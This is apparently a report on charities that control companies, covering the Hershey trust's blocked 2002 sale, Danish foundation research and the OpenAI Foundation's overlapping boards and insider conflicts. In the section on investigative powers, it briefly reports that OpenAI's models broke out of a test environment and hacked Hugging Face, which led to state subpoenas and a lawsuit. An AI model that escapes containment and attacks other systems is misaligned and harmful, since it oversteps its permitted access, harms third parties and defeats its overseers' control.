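# Charities that control companies: how boards come to serve insiders, and what attorneys general can do about it

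## Charities that own companies, and why attorneys general supervise them

Some American charities hold enough voting shares in a business to choose its directors. A trust that pays for a boarding school in Pennsylvania controls the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker. Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has controlled OpenAI Group, the company behind ChatGPT. Charities have no owners. Their trustees or directors decide how to use the charity's votes, and the people the charity exists to help can seldom remove or sue them. The state attorney general, a state's chief law officer, is mainly responsible for supervising the board and represents the beneficiaries of charities in that state.

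### How a charity comes to control a company

The shares often come as a gift from the company's founder. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff 2008) describes the Hershey case. Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, founded a school for orphan boys in 1909. In 1918, three years after Catherine died, he gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including company shares then worth $60 million. The public learned of the gift five years later, from a newspaper. The deed didn't require the trustees to keep the shares, but they kept most of them, and in 2002 Hershey stock still made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets.

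A charity can also start the business itself. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and later ran its commercial work through a for-profit subsidiary. In an October 2025 recapitalization, investors and the nonprofit exchanged their claims on that subsidiary for shares in OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It ended the year with about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces in part.

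Control need not match ownership. A company can issue two classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Take an invented company with 100 shares, 25 of which carry ten votes each while the other 75 carry one. Whoever holds the 25 owns a quarter of the company and casts 250 of its 325 votes, or 77%. Hershey has a dual-class structure of this sort, and Klick and Sitkoff give the trust 32% of the shares and 77% of the votes in 2002. (Both figures are slightly high, because they include some shares that the trust's corporate trustee held for other estates and trusts.)

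The gap between equity and control is wider at OpenAI. The Foundation has about 26% of the equity, not counting the extra rights, but its Class N shares give its board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation keeps this power for as long as it holds those shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

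The gap affects incentives. If the Hershey trustees vote in a way that lowers the company's value by $100, the trust loses about $32, the other shareholders lose the rest, and the trustees personally lose nothing.

### Trusts, nonprofit corporations and the duties of their boards

American charities mostly take one of two legal forms. A charitable trust is property that trustees hold for a public purpose, with no owners and usually no end date. A nonprofit corporation is a company without shareholders. Its directors run it for the purpose stated in its founding certificate. Hershey's charity is a trust and OpenAI's is a corporation. Nonprofit corporations are far more common, though the law on supervising them grew out of charitable trust law.

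Trustees and directors both owe fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty (to act for the charity and its purpose, not for themselves) and care (to manage its affairs competently). Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for the states, trustees who control a corporation must also choose directors who will manage it in the best interests of the beneficiaries.

The duty of loyalty is stricter for a trust than for a corporation, a point the Delaware Supreme Court settled for Delaware in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The F.M. Kirby Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit corporation, owned 15% of Alleghany, and those shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Fred Kirby was president of the foundation and chairman of Alleghany, and all four foundation directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock. In 1985, a tax deadline forced the foundation to sell its Alleghany shares, and it swapped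 them for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Delaware's attorney general wanted the court to judge the swap by trust law, which prohibits almost all self-dealing.

The court refused because the founder had chosen a corporation in 1931, and the judges thought that choice deserved the same respect as a decision to create a trust. In a nonprofit corporation, a deal in which directors have a personal interest can stand if independent directors approve it. Otherwise, the interested directors must prove to a court that both the price and the bargaining were fair. The court upheld the Kirby swap under these rules and added that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets."

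This matters for OpenAI because its Foundation is also a Delaware corporation. According to OpenAI Report Card (2026), a page by critics of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. That overlap is not in itself a breach of duty under the Kirby standard, but it is a reason to look hard at what the board does.

### Why nobody inside has a reason to watch

In a private trust, such as one a parent sets up for a child, the beneficiary watches the trustees and has both money at stake and the right to sue. This is why trust law traditionally requires a private trust to have an identifiable beneficiary. A charitable trust serves a purpose rather than identifiable beneficiaries. The law treats even the pupils at the Hershey school as conduits through which a benefit reaches the public, and in 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court held that the school's alumni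 association could not sue the trustees.

Companies have other checks on their managers. Shareholders who dislike the management can sell, and the falling price can attract a bidder who takes over the company and replaces the managers. A large shareholder can also press for changes directly, since it gains from them. Charities lack these checks because they have no shares to buy.

Agency cost is economists' term for the value lost because the people who manage property do not fully serve those they manage it for. When a charity controls a company, two sets of agency costs can add up. The trustees have little personal reason to press the company's managers, and their votes block any takeover that would otherwise put pressure on those managers. Klick and Sitkoff give an example from the years after the Second World War, when Americans wanted more chocolate than Hershey could make. Milton Hershey's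 successor worried that swings in the cocoa price would endanger the school's dividends, so he rationed the company's products, did not expand its factories, and had silos built to store beans.

Insider capture happens when a charity's board comes to favour insiders over the stated beneficiaries, the people or purpose named in its founding document. Insiders are the directors, managers, employees, investors and local interests who can gain from how the charity uses its power over the company. Capture need not be illegal, or even cynical. A school charity's trustee who votes to keep a factory open out of sympathy for the neighbours has taken no bribe, but if the school loses money as a result, the effect on the pupils is much the same as if the trustee had.

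The Kirby case also illustrates that holding on to power is different from capture. Fred Kirby was the foundation's only voting member for eleven years, although its certificate required three. He then secretly made his wife and four children members, and they voted his siblings off the board. The court accepted that he was securing his own family's control, but declined to remove him because it found neither financial harm to the foundation nor personal profit. Under his management, the assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million, helped by a large bequest. By the court's reasoning, an attorney general who looked only at who held the seats would have misjudged the foundation.

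### Where the attorney general's authority comes from

A charity has no owner, so the state attorney general acts in an owner's place. Every state attorney general has the role of *parens patriae*, which the legal scholar Evelyn Brody traces to the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country. The role includes a common-law power (one that judges developed, without a statute) to enforce charitable trusts in court. In Delaware, the court in the Kirby case compared a charity's beneficiaries to the shareholders of an ordinary company, with the attorney general acting on their behalf.

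Delaware has authority over the OpenAI Foundation because the Foundation is incorporated there, and Delaware law sets its directors' duties wherever they meet. California's authority comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The older text, in the California Government Code's *Uniform Supervision Of Trustees For Charitable Purposes Act* (2009), covers charitable corporations, trustees and other bodies that hold property for charitable purposes. The Act also applies to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as the Foundation does. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets.

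This authority covers the charity, but not always the company it owns. In a 1980 case, published on Leagle, New York's attorney general sued a company whose shares a charity had received as an outright gift. He claimed breach of fiduciary duty and sought dividends, but the state's highest court held that he lacked standing, the legal right to bring that case. The ruling covers one state and, in the court's words, "these particular circumstances", but it explains why so much supervision works through the charity's board.

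### The powers, from weakest to strongest

Supervision begins with registration. Under the California Attorney General's *Regulations Adopted Pursuant to the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers*, a charity must file its founding documents with the attorney general, so the office at least knows the charity's purpose. The office can refuse, suspend or revoke registration when a charity violates the Act that these regulations implement.

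Most states also require charities to report regularly, and many allow the attorney general to investigate. In autumn 2026, California and Delaware both subpoenaed OpenAI after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*; Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Delaware had cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier.

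A duty to give notice is stronger because it gives the attorney general time to act before a decision takes effect, though notice alone doesn't block the decision. In Pennsylvania, a charitable trust that received voting control of a public company from the trust's founder must give at least 60 days' notice before a deal that would end that control, according to a summary from the DCBA, a bar association in the state. The OpenAI Foundation has promised California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain actions, including a change of control of OpenAI Group.

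The attorney general can use that time to object, though most objections are small. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026), a widow asked the court to recognise her as sole director of her late husband's foundation, effective from the day in 2023 when she gave away about $80,000 of its money. The attorney general accepted her as director but opposed the backdating. The magistrate also recommended against backdating, reasoning that the court could not date an election before it happened.

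The same power gave the attorneys general leverage over OpenAI. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Kirby court said that an attorney general who does not challenge a conflicted transaction in effect ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

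An attorney general's strongest power is to sue. A California court that finds for the attorney general can make the charity, the individuals involved or both pay the state's reasonable costs. If the charity pays, it has less money for its beneficiaries, which is presumably why the statute asks judges to divide the costs fairly. Not every suit against a charity-controlled company is a charity case. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair business practices. The state could make the same claims against a company that no charity controls.

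Attorneys general may not use these powers well. Most are elected politicians, and Klick and Sitkoff report that most offices assign few or no lawyers to charities. Close scrutiny is unlikely unless a case reaches the newspapers, and then the attorney general may be tempted to serve voters at the charity's expense. In the Kirby case, Delaware's attorney general complained that the beneficiaries had to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law puts the burden of protecting them on the attorney general, who would also have to enforce even a flat ban on self-dealing.

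### Needy children and all of humanity

The difficulty of the job depends a good deal on who the beneficiaries are. Hershey's 1909 deed required the school to stand in one Pennsylvania township and to admit only "poor, healthy, white, male orphans" aged four to eight, with preference to the three nearest counties, then the rest of the state, then the rest of the country. The trustees could not spend the money on anything else. Later amendments removed the limits on race and sex, raised the age limit and replaced the orphan requirement with a requirement that children lack adequate care from a parent.

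An outsider can check the results for a class like this. When Klick and Sitkoff wrote, the school had about 1,700 pupils, from families with an average income just under $14,000, and the trust was worth $8.8 billion, or more than $5 million a pupil. Yet at the start of 2005 the school served no more children than in 1963. People can disagree about the cause, but they don't need a theory of what is good to see that something is wrong.

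OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice accordingly named "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries of the OpenAI Foundation, whose $167 billion comes to about $20 per person.

OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, which includes its own engineers and investors as well as the people of San Francisco. That is a bigger problem than how thinly the benefits are spread. A board can justify releasing a new model quickly by pointing to the patients and students it will help, or justify holding it back by pointing to the people it might harm. No measure like a school's enrolment can show which decision is right. An attorney general can still ask whether a decision served the mission, because the mission includes safe development and does not make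 investors' returns an end in themselves. But the answer will depend on disputed technical judgments about AI, which state charity lawyers do not usually make.

When a charity's beneficiaries are all of humanity, few of them also vote in any one state. Brody writes that a charity's founders, funders and board, rather than the state, choose whom it serves. Attorneys general are still drawn to favor their own states. The California memorandum describes the Foundation's charitable assets in the state as benefiting "the People of California". In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta listed a promise that the company would stay in California among the concessions he had won, alongside safety. It's hard to see how most of humanity benefits from the company staying there.

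### The two main cases and the order of the work

In 2002 the Hershey trustees tried to sell their controlling stake so that the school would no longer depend on one company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them, and they abandoned the sale.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalization in return for written commitments on safety and on the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company.

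Together, the two cases cover most of what an attorney general may have to do about such a charity. The office has to recognise a board that serves insiders, ideally before anyone proposes a deal. If the board wants to sell the company, someone must judge whether the sale helps the stated beneficiaries, and in a restructuring someone must also work out what the charity's share is worth. Any conditions on approval need careful drafting and then years of checking. The attorney general can go to court if a board breaks those conditions or its duties. If the attorney general does nothing, donors, tax authorities and other regulators are left to act, as far as the law allows.

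## How to tell when a charity's board serves insiders

Boards do not report that they serve insiders, so an attorney general has to infer it from the directors' circumstances and decisions. The circumstances usually come to light first, and many are conflicts of interest. A director has a conflict when a personal interest, such as shares in a supplier, could be at odds with the charity's purpose. Because a director can have a conflict without acting on it, showing that a board serves insiders takes a pattern of decisions that favour them.

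A board can have a conflict of interest without serving insiders. In the Kirby case the directors had an obvious conflict, and the court still upheld the share swap. A conflict is therefore a reason to examine particular decisions, and the examination may clear the board. Directors with no financial stake may still defer to a chief executive because he is their only source of information, or because the staff would leave with him.

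### How insiders gain a hold on a board

Many charity boards choose their own successors. Nobody outside can vote a director out, and directors tend to pick people they know, so a board that starts to favour the company can keep doing so after its original members retire. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) describes boards like this in Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies. The average foundation director there had served 9.8 years, compared with 6.8 years at listed companies that no foundation owned. Long service is a weak sign by itself, but it means more when the new directors keep coming from the company's management or its business partners. An outside body can choose the directors instead, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences does for the whole board of the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg.

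A takeover could remove a bad board, but nonprofits are taken over less often than for-profits. The Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership* describes research finding that hospital systems bought 4.8% of American for-profit hospitals each year and about 2.8% of similar nonprofits. The gap was widest among hospitals that performed poorly.

Shared directors are the easiest sign to check, since checking only requires comparing the member lists of the charity's and the company's boards. If the same people sit on both, the charity's directors are judging their own work. They also spend most of their hours on company business and come to see its problems as management does. An attorney general can ask whether the charity's board ever meets separately from the company's, with its own minutes and lawyers.

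Directors may also own part of a firm that trades with the company. Suppose a charity owns 26% of a company, the company pays a supplier $100 million too much, and one of the charity's directors owns a tenth of the supplier. The charity loses about $26 million and the director gains about $10 million, while the accounts show only a large contract. To find such deals, someone has to compare the directors' investments with the company's suppliers and customers. Danish foundations must disclose all their conflicted transactions in audited reports to a regulator. Hansmann and Thomsen think this may partly explain why very few cases of self-dealing have surfaced there.

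Pay and prestige give directors a reason to keep their seats, and so to avoid quarrels with anyone who could make their position difficult. Danish foundation directors earned about $13,600 a year on average, a third of what directors of other listed companies earned, and one in ten was unpaid. Some American trustees have earned much more. In the 1990s those of Hawaii's Bishop Estate, which supports a school, each took more than $800,000 a year, and Pennsylvania's attorney general has looked into the Hershey trustees' pay and a land purchase they made. The directors of a charity that runs a large business can come to regard business pay as normal. Hwang and Lund (2025) observe in *Nonprofit Enterprise* that such organisations typically have highly paid managers whose work is not mainly charitable. A fee from the company's board on top of the charity's deserves particular attention, because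 a director who falls out with management may lose it.

Outsiders can't easily see what information a board receives. A charity's directors are mostly part-timers who learn about the company from its managers, who decide what to report and when. The warning signs are a board with no staff or advisers of its own, and directors who hear about major decisions only after they are made.

A board may also depend on people who can leave. Hershey's brands and factories would survive a walkout by its managers, but much of an AI lab's value lies in researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, and the lab constantly needs new money from investors. Some economists hold that a nonprofit, because it has no owners, tends to become a kind of cooperative run according to the wishes of its elite staff, an idea first applied to doctors in nonprofit hospitals. A warning sign is that the board reverses a decision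 after staff threaten to quit or investors threaten to withhold money.

Local pressure is gentler. Trustees often live among the people whose jobs depend on the company, and they may sympathize with them and also want to avoid a fight with local politicians. The sign is that trustees justify a decision with a reason, such as jobs or the future of the town, that has no basis in the founding document, so checking for it requires reading that document. The charter of Denmark's Hempel Foundation, for example, puts the continuation of the Hempel companies first and gives charity what is left over, so directors there who protect the company are doing what the founder asked. Danish employees may also elect a third of a foundation's directors, though they do so at only about a fifth of foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen found no significant link between employees' seats and profits, but counting seats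 would miss informal pressure.

### Whether disclosure laws change behaviour

These signs help only if somebody can see them, and American states differ a great deal in what they make charities disclose. Desai and Yetman (2006), in *Constraining Managers without Owners*, used these differences to test whether such laws affect how charities behave. They scored each state from 0 to 11 on laws that help officials detect misconduct, such as compulsory registration, audits and notice of large asset sales, and from 0 to 6 on laws that help officials prosecute it. They then compared states using 51,917 tax returns from public charities for 1987 to 2000 and 38,560 from private foundations, which mainly make grants, for 1994 to 2000. They left out schools and hospitals.

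Outright theft seldom shows up in a tax return, so researchers measured what attorneys general treat as warning signs. For charities, these were managers' pay, the share of spending that went to the cause, and fundraising that cost at least as much as it brought in. For foundations, they measured managers' pay and how much the foundation gave away compared with the legal minimum.

Charities behaved better in states with more laws for detecting misconduct, though the differences were mostly small. In states with two more of these laws, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles, the share of a charity's spending that reached its cause was about half a percentage point higher, the odds of wasteful fundraising were roughly a third lower, and foundations gave away more, by about 8% of the legal minimum. Laws for prosecuting misconduct were mostly not associated with any further improvement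 after accounting for detection laws. In the published version, Desai and Yetman (2015) associate better conduct with both laws for detecting misconduct and laws for punishing it.

Charities that sold more of their buildings and equipment paid their officers more, as one would expect if managers were taking some of the proceeds. This link was about a quarter weaker in states where charities must notify the attorney general of large asset sales. The estimate is only borderline significant, but it is more persuasive than the other results because it ties a particular law to the behaviour the law targets.

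The broader results may not show that stricter laws improve charities. States choose their laws, and a state whose voters care about charities may have both stricter rules and better charities. Desai and Yetman tried to avoid this problem by using only the variation in laws that they could predict from factors such as a state's population and economic output. That works only if those factors have no other effect on charities, which is a strong assumption. They also measured each state's laws at a single point in time and applied that measure to up to 14 years of returns.

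In that snapshot Delaware had one of the 11 detection laws, a duty to notify the attorney general of lawsuits, while California had eight. Delaware, whose law governs the OpenAI Foundation's directors, was therefore close to the bottom of the table. Desai and Yetman suggest that detection laws work because donors stop giving to a charity at the first hint of wrongdoing. If they are right, the laws should have less effect on the Foundation, which depends on its shares in one company rather than on donations.

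Their payout measure doesn't fit the OpenAI Foundation either. It is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) points out, so the rule that private foundations distribute about 5% of their assets a year does not apply. Five percent of its shares was worth about $7 billion at the end of 2025. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, has spoken of $1 billion for 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which is a reasonable explanation for the lower figure now but would be a weaker one after a stock market listing.

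### Managerial distance in Denmark

American charities seldom control large companies, so the best evidence on how a charity's board affects its company comes from Denmark. Hansmann and Thomsen began with a puzzle. Nobody can remove the directors of a Danish foundation, and their pay does not depend on profits, so one would expect high agency costs. Yet their companies are about as profitable as others. From 1982 to 1992 the average return on equity was 11.4% at foundation-owned companies and 10.9% at companies with dispersed investors. (The comparison may flatter the foundations, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other companies, which then drop out of the figures.)

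To look for an explanation, the researchers compared foundations that held more than half the votes in 110 companies from 2003 to 2008. They scored each foundation from 0 to 5 on "managerial distance", a phrase they had used in an earlier paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*. It roughly means how separate the foundation's board is from the people who run the company. A foundation earns one point each for sharing no more than two directors with the company, having its own address, controlling more than one company, and having a general charitable purpose. It earns another if outsiders own some of the company's shares, either privately or through the stock exchange.

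Companies whose foundations scored 0 earned an average of 3.3% a year on their assets, and those whose foundations scored 5 earned 12.6%. With size, age, industry and year held constant, each point went with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, against an average of 5%. Overlap between the boards had a more complicated relationship with profit:

| Share of the foundation's board made up of company directors and executives | Share of observations | Average return on assets |
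|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 75% to just under 100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

On a typical board of six, results were best when the foundation and the company shared one or two directors. Hansmann and Thomsen conjecture that this much overlap can keep the foundation informed while leaving it independent. The figure for no overlap rests on only about eight companies, so it is weak evidence for a rule.

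Profit could also produce distance, since a rich company finds it easier to list its shares and can afford a separate office for its foundation. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen scored 84 foundations as they stood in 1998. Those scores predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, while 1998 profits did not predict later profits and were associated with lower scores later on. That is some evidence that distance comes first, although one year's profit is a noisy measure. The link vanished when they compared each company only with itself over time, but scores hardly changed in five years, so that test had little variation to use. No single item on the list was reliably linked to profit by itself, so an official who counted only shared directors would be going beyond the evidence.

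When Danish savings banks became companies after 1988, the law required each bank's own directors to hold a majority of the seats on its foundation's board. Several of these banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and a public scandal followed, partly over how poorly the foundations had monitored them. Parliament had early results from this research when it dropped the requirement in 2011.

Profit is a sensible way to judge most Danish foundations, whose founders wanted the company to thrive. It is a poor way to judge OpenAI, because the mission may sometimes require the company to give up revenue, for instance by delaying a model, and a board captured by insiders might produce excellent returns. A finding about chief executives probably carries over better, because a charity has little control over its company if its board cannot replace the person in charge, whatever the charity's goals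 are. For each extra point of distance, the odds that a company replaced its chief executive in a given year were about 1.6 times as high, and the relationship was stronger at companies doing badly.

### November 2023: votes against staff

OpenAI's board tried to remove the company's chief executive in 2023. The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to dismiss him, and investors, including Microsoft, the largest, had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned.

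Over the following days investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Employees had money as well as loyalties at stake, since many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had agreed to return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, still has his seat.

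A register of directors' interests would not have revealed this risk. The directors used a power they clearly had, and lost because the company would have been worth little without its staff. Had they held out, the nonprofit might have controlled a company with few staff while Microsoft employed the researchers, so giving in may even have been best for the mission. Outsiders will find it hard to judge a board that gives in to threats to leave, because a faithful board and a captured one can make the same concession.

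The episode also raised the question of whether the board was well informed about the company. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor, by then the chair, replied that a law firm's review had found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The review also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. On either account, it is striking that the directors could learn of the company's most important product this way.

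Staff and investors now have far more to protect. Brockman, who returned with Altman, testified that he held shares worth about $30 billion (*OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The company's valuation had reached $852 billion. After the 2025 recapitalization, Microsoft held about 27%, slightly more than the Foundation. The Foundation still appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but critics of the deal note in Not For Private Gain's *November update* that the Foundation shares the power to remove them.

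Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control of its business "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. A lack of intervention is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a board that agreed with the company's decisions would have no reason to intervene. But the obvious attempt to intervene was the board's 2023 dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman, and most of the directors who voted for it have since left the board.

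### Nine directors out of eleven

A foundation fails Hansmann and Thomsen's test of separation if it shares more than two directors with its company. In October 2026, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Until July, seven of eight did. Then two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, links the appointments to a stock market listing that might come in 2027.

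In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board. His appointment met a commitment to California to have a second director who stays off the company's board. He and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

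OpenAI describes its directors other than Altman as independent, seemingly in the common sense that they don't work for the company. But most of them sit on the company's board, so they aren't independent of that board.

There are arguments for having the same directors on both boards. Directors who attend company meetings hear early about a model's problems, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee needs that information because it can require OpenAI to halt a release. Shared directors can also act quickly because one board doesn't have to brief and persuade the other. The Foundation and the company have the same stated mission, and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the structure as a way for mission and commercial success to advance together. Taylor has argued that the better the company does, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can give away.

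The Danish figures support the argument from knowledge, but only for one or two directors. Kolter and Christiano can learn a good deal as observers, which suggests that directors don't need a vote on the company's board to learn about the company. Speed matters in an emergency, but a safety review that never delays anything is probably not thorough. Taylor's argument holds for the grants budget, but not when a model would earn a great deal if released now and the mission gives reason to hold it back. Decisions like that are the main reason to want a charity in control.

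The two boards overlap least on the Safety and Security Committee, which handles such decisions. Its chair, Kolter, and Christiano, a member, are the only two directors who do not sit on both boards. They serve with D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, who sit on both.

The Foundation also hires from the company. In June 2026 it was still looking for an executive director. Inside Philanthropy names five other senior people, three of whom had worked at OpenAI, including Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's programme on the risks of advanced AI. Experience of the company is useful, but it also means that the Foundation's directors may get much of their advice from people with friends, and possibly shares, in the business the directors supervise. An executive director from elsewhere might help, but in the Danish evidence, companies whose foundations had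 their own full-time chief executive earned 2.8 percentage points less on their assets, perhaps because such executives come to identify with the company.

### Shares in the companies that OpenAI deals with

Much of the public detail about OpenAI insiders' private investments came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. A court document showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The OpenAI Report Card counts about nine such companies.

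The largest holding by far is Altman's stake in Helion Energy, a startup trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. The Report Card puts the stake at about $1.7 billion and says OpenAI has been discussing a power purchase with Helion. Altman testified that securing energy and computing resources takes up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, and GeekWire reported that for a while he did this while also chairing Helion's board. He left that board in March 2026 because the two companies were looking to work together.

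The second case is Cerebras, a chipmaker that agreed to sell OpenAI computing power around the turn of the year. The American Bazaar puts the contract at more than $10 billion, and the Report Card puts it at $20 billion. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. Taylor has a different kind of tie, as he runs Sierra, an AI startup that is one of OpenAI's official partners.

Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. People often cite his lack of shares as a safeguard because it gives him less reason to put profit before the mission. But it also removes a protection, since a chief executive who owns much of his company loses money when it overpays a supplier. Altman's disclosed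 wealth is largely on the supplier's side of such deals.

Sam Altman denies that his investments influenced OpenAI's decisions. According to Outlook Business, he said in court that he had stayed out of discussions where a conflict could arise and called this routine corporate practice. If the records support this, OpenAI handled these conflicts in the ordinary way, and they are not evidence of capture. But recusal is a weaker safeguard for a chief executive than for an outside director, because the employees who negotiate with Helion still report to Altman and presumably know what he owns.

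Cerebras is probably a better case to test than Helion. OpenAI has signed a contract with Cerebras, and other companies sell computing power, so an expert could compare prices. Nobody yet sells fusion power commercially, so a fair price for Helion's is much harder to establish. An attorney general could ask for minutes showing who took part in the Cerebras decision and whether OpenAI sought other offers. Of the Foundation's eight directors at the time, only Altman and D'Angelo are reported to own Cerebras shares. If the other six had no interest in the deal, there were enough of them to review it properly.

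OpenAI Group signed the contract, not the Foundation, so the Kirby rules on a charity's own transactions may not apply directly. The Foundation's directors still have a duty to supervise OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls. Nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and they would have to answer for its contract as directors of the charity.

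## Reviewing a proposed sale of the company: Hershey, 2002

When a charity proposes to sell a company it controls, the attorney general has to judge whether the charity's stated beneficiaries would be better off with the money or with the shares. Blocking a good sale can hurt them as much as approving a bad one. The Hershey trust existed to raise and teach needy children, yet in 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general fought its plan to sell the company mainly to protect jobs in the Hershey area.

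### From a warning to an auction

In December 2001, shortly after Enron collapsed, Deputy Attorney General Mark Pacella spoke to the Hershey trustees about possible mismanagement. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*, state officials told them it might be risky to keep half the trust's value in one company.

The warning was sound. If ten companies have the same expected return and their returns are unrelated, splitting money equally among them instead of buying one doesn't change the expected return. It does cut the variance (a measure of how widely results spread) to a tenth, because good years at some companies offset bad years at others. Hershey's profits depended on cocoa and sugar prices, and the school earned nothing extra for bearing that risk.

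The trustees learned that a sale might bring $10 billion to $12 billion, and that spring they quietly decided to pursue one. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 25 July 2002. Klick and Sitkoff report that Hershey's shares closed at $78.30 that day, up from $62.50 the day before. Hershey's chief executive recorded a message saying that he disagreed with the trust. Residents put up yard signs and held a "Derail the Sale" rally, and six former trustees publicly opposed the plan.

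The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor as a Republican. His Democratic rival, Ed Rendell, also opposed the sale. Fisher's office had urged the trustees to diversify but had not advocated a sale, and on 6 August he met several of them to press for other ways to diversify. The trustees spent the next day considering his proposals and decided to continue with the sale process. On 12 August he asked the Orphans' Court, which has jurisdiction over the trust, to make any sale subject to its approval. On 23 August he asked it to stop the trustees from committing to a sale in the meantime.

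At the hearing on 3 September, the attorney general's main witness, former Hershey chief executive Richard Zimmerman, said he expected a buyer to cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the main Hershey factory, which was nearly a hundred years old. The trustees' investment adviser testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's, but conceded that the school had never run short of money. The next day Judge Warren Morgan granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked a sale until a court could decide the case. The trustees appealed, and most legal experts quoted in the press expected them to win.

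Bids arrived while the appeal was pending. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. By the time the trustees met on 17 September, their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours they voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The next day Hershey's shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00. The appeal court also upheld the injunction that day, by four votes to one, but the trustees' vote had already made it unnecessary.

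Morgan lifted the injunction in October but ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control. In November Fisher lost the election. A week later he announced that ten trustees would leave the board, including all seven who had wanted to continue with the sale.

### Two meanings of "the public"

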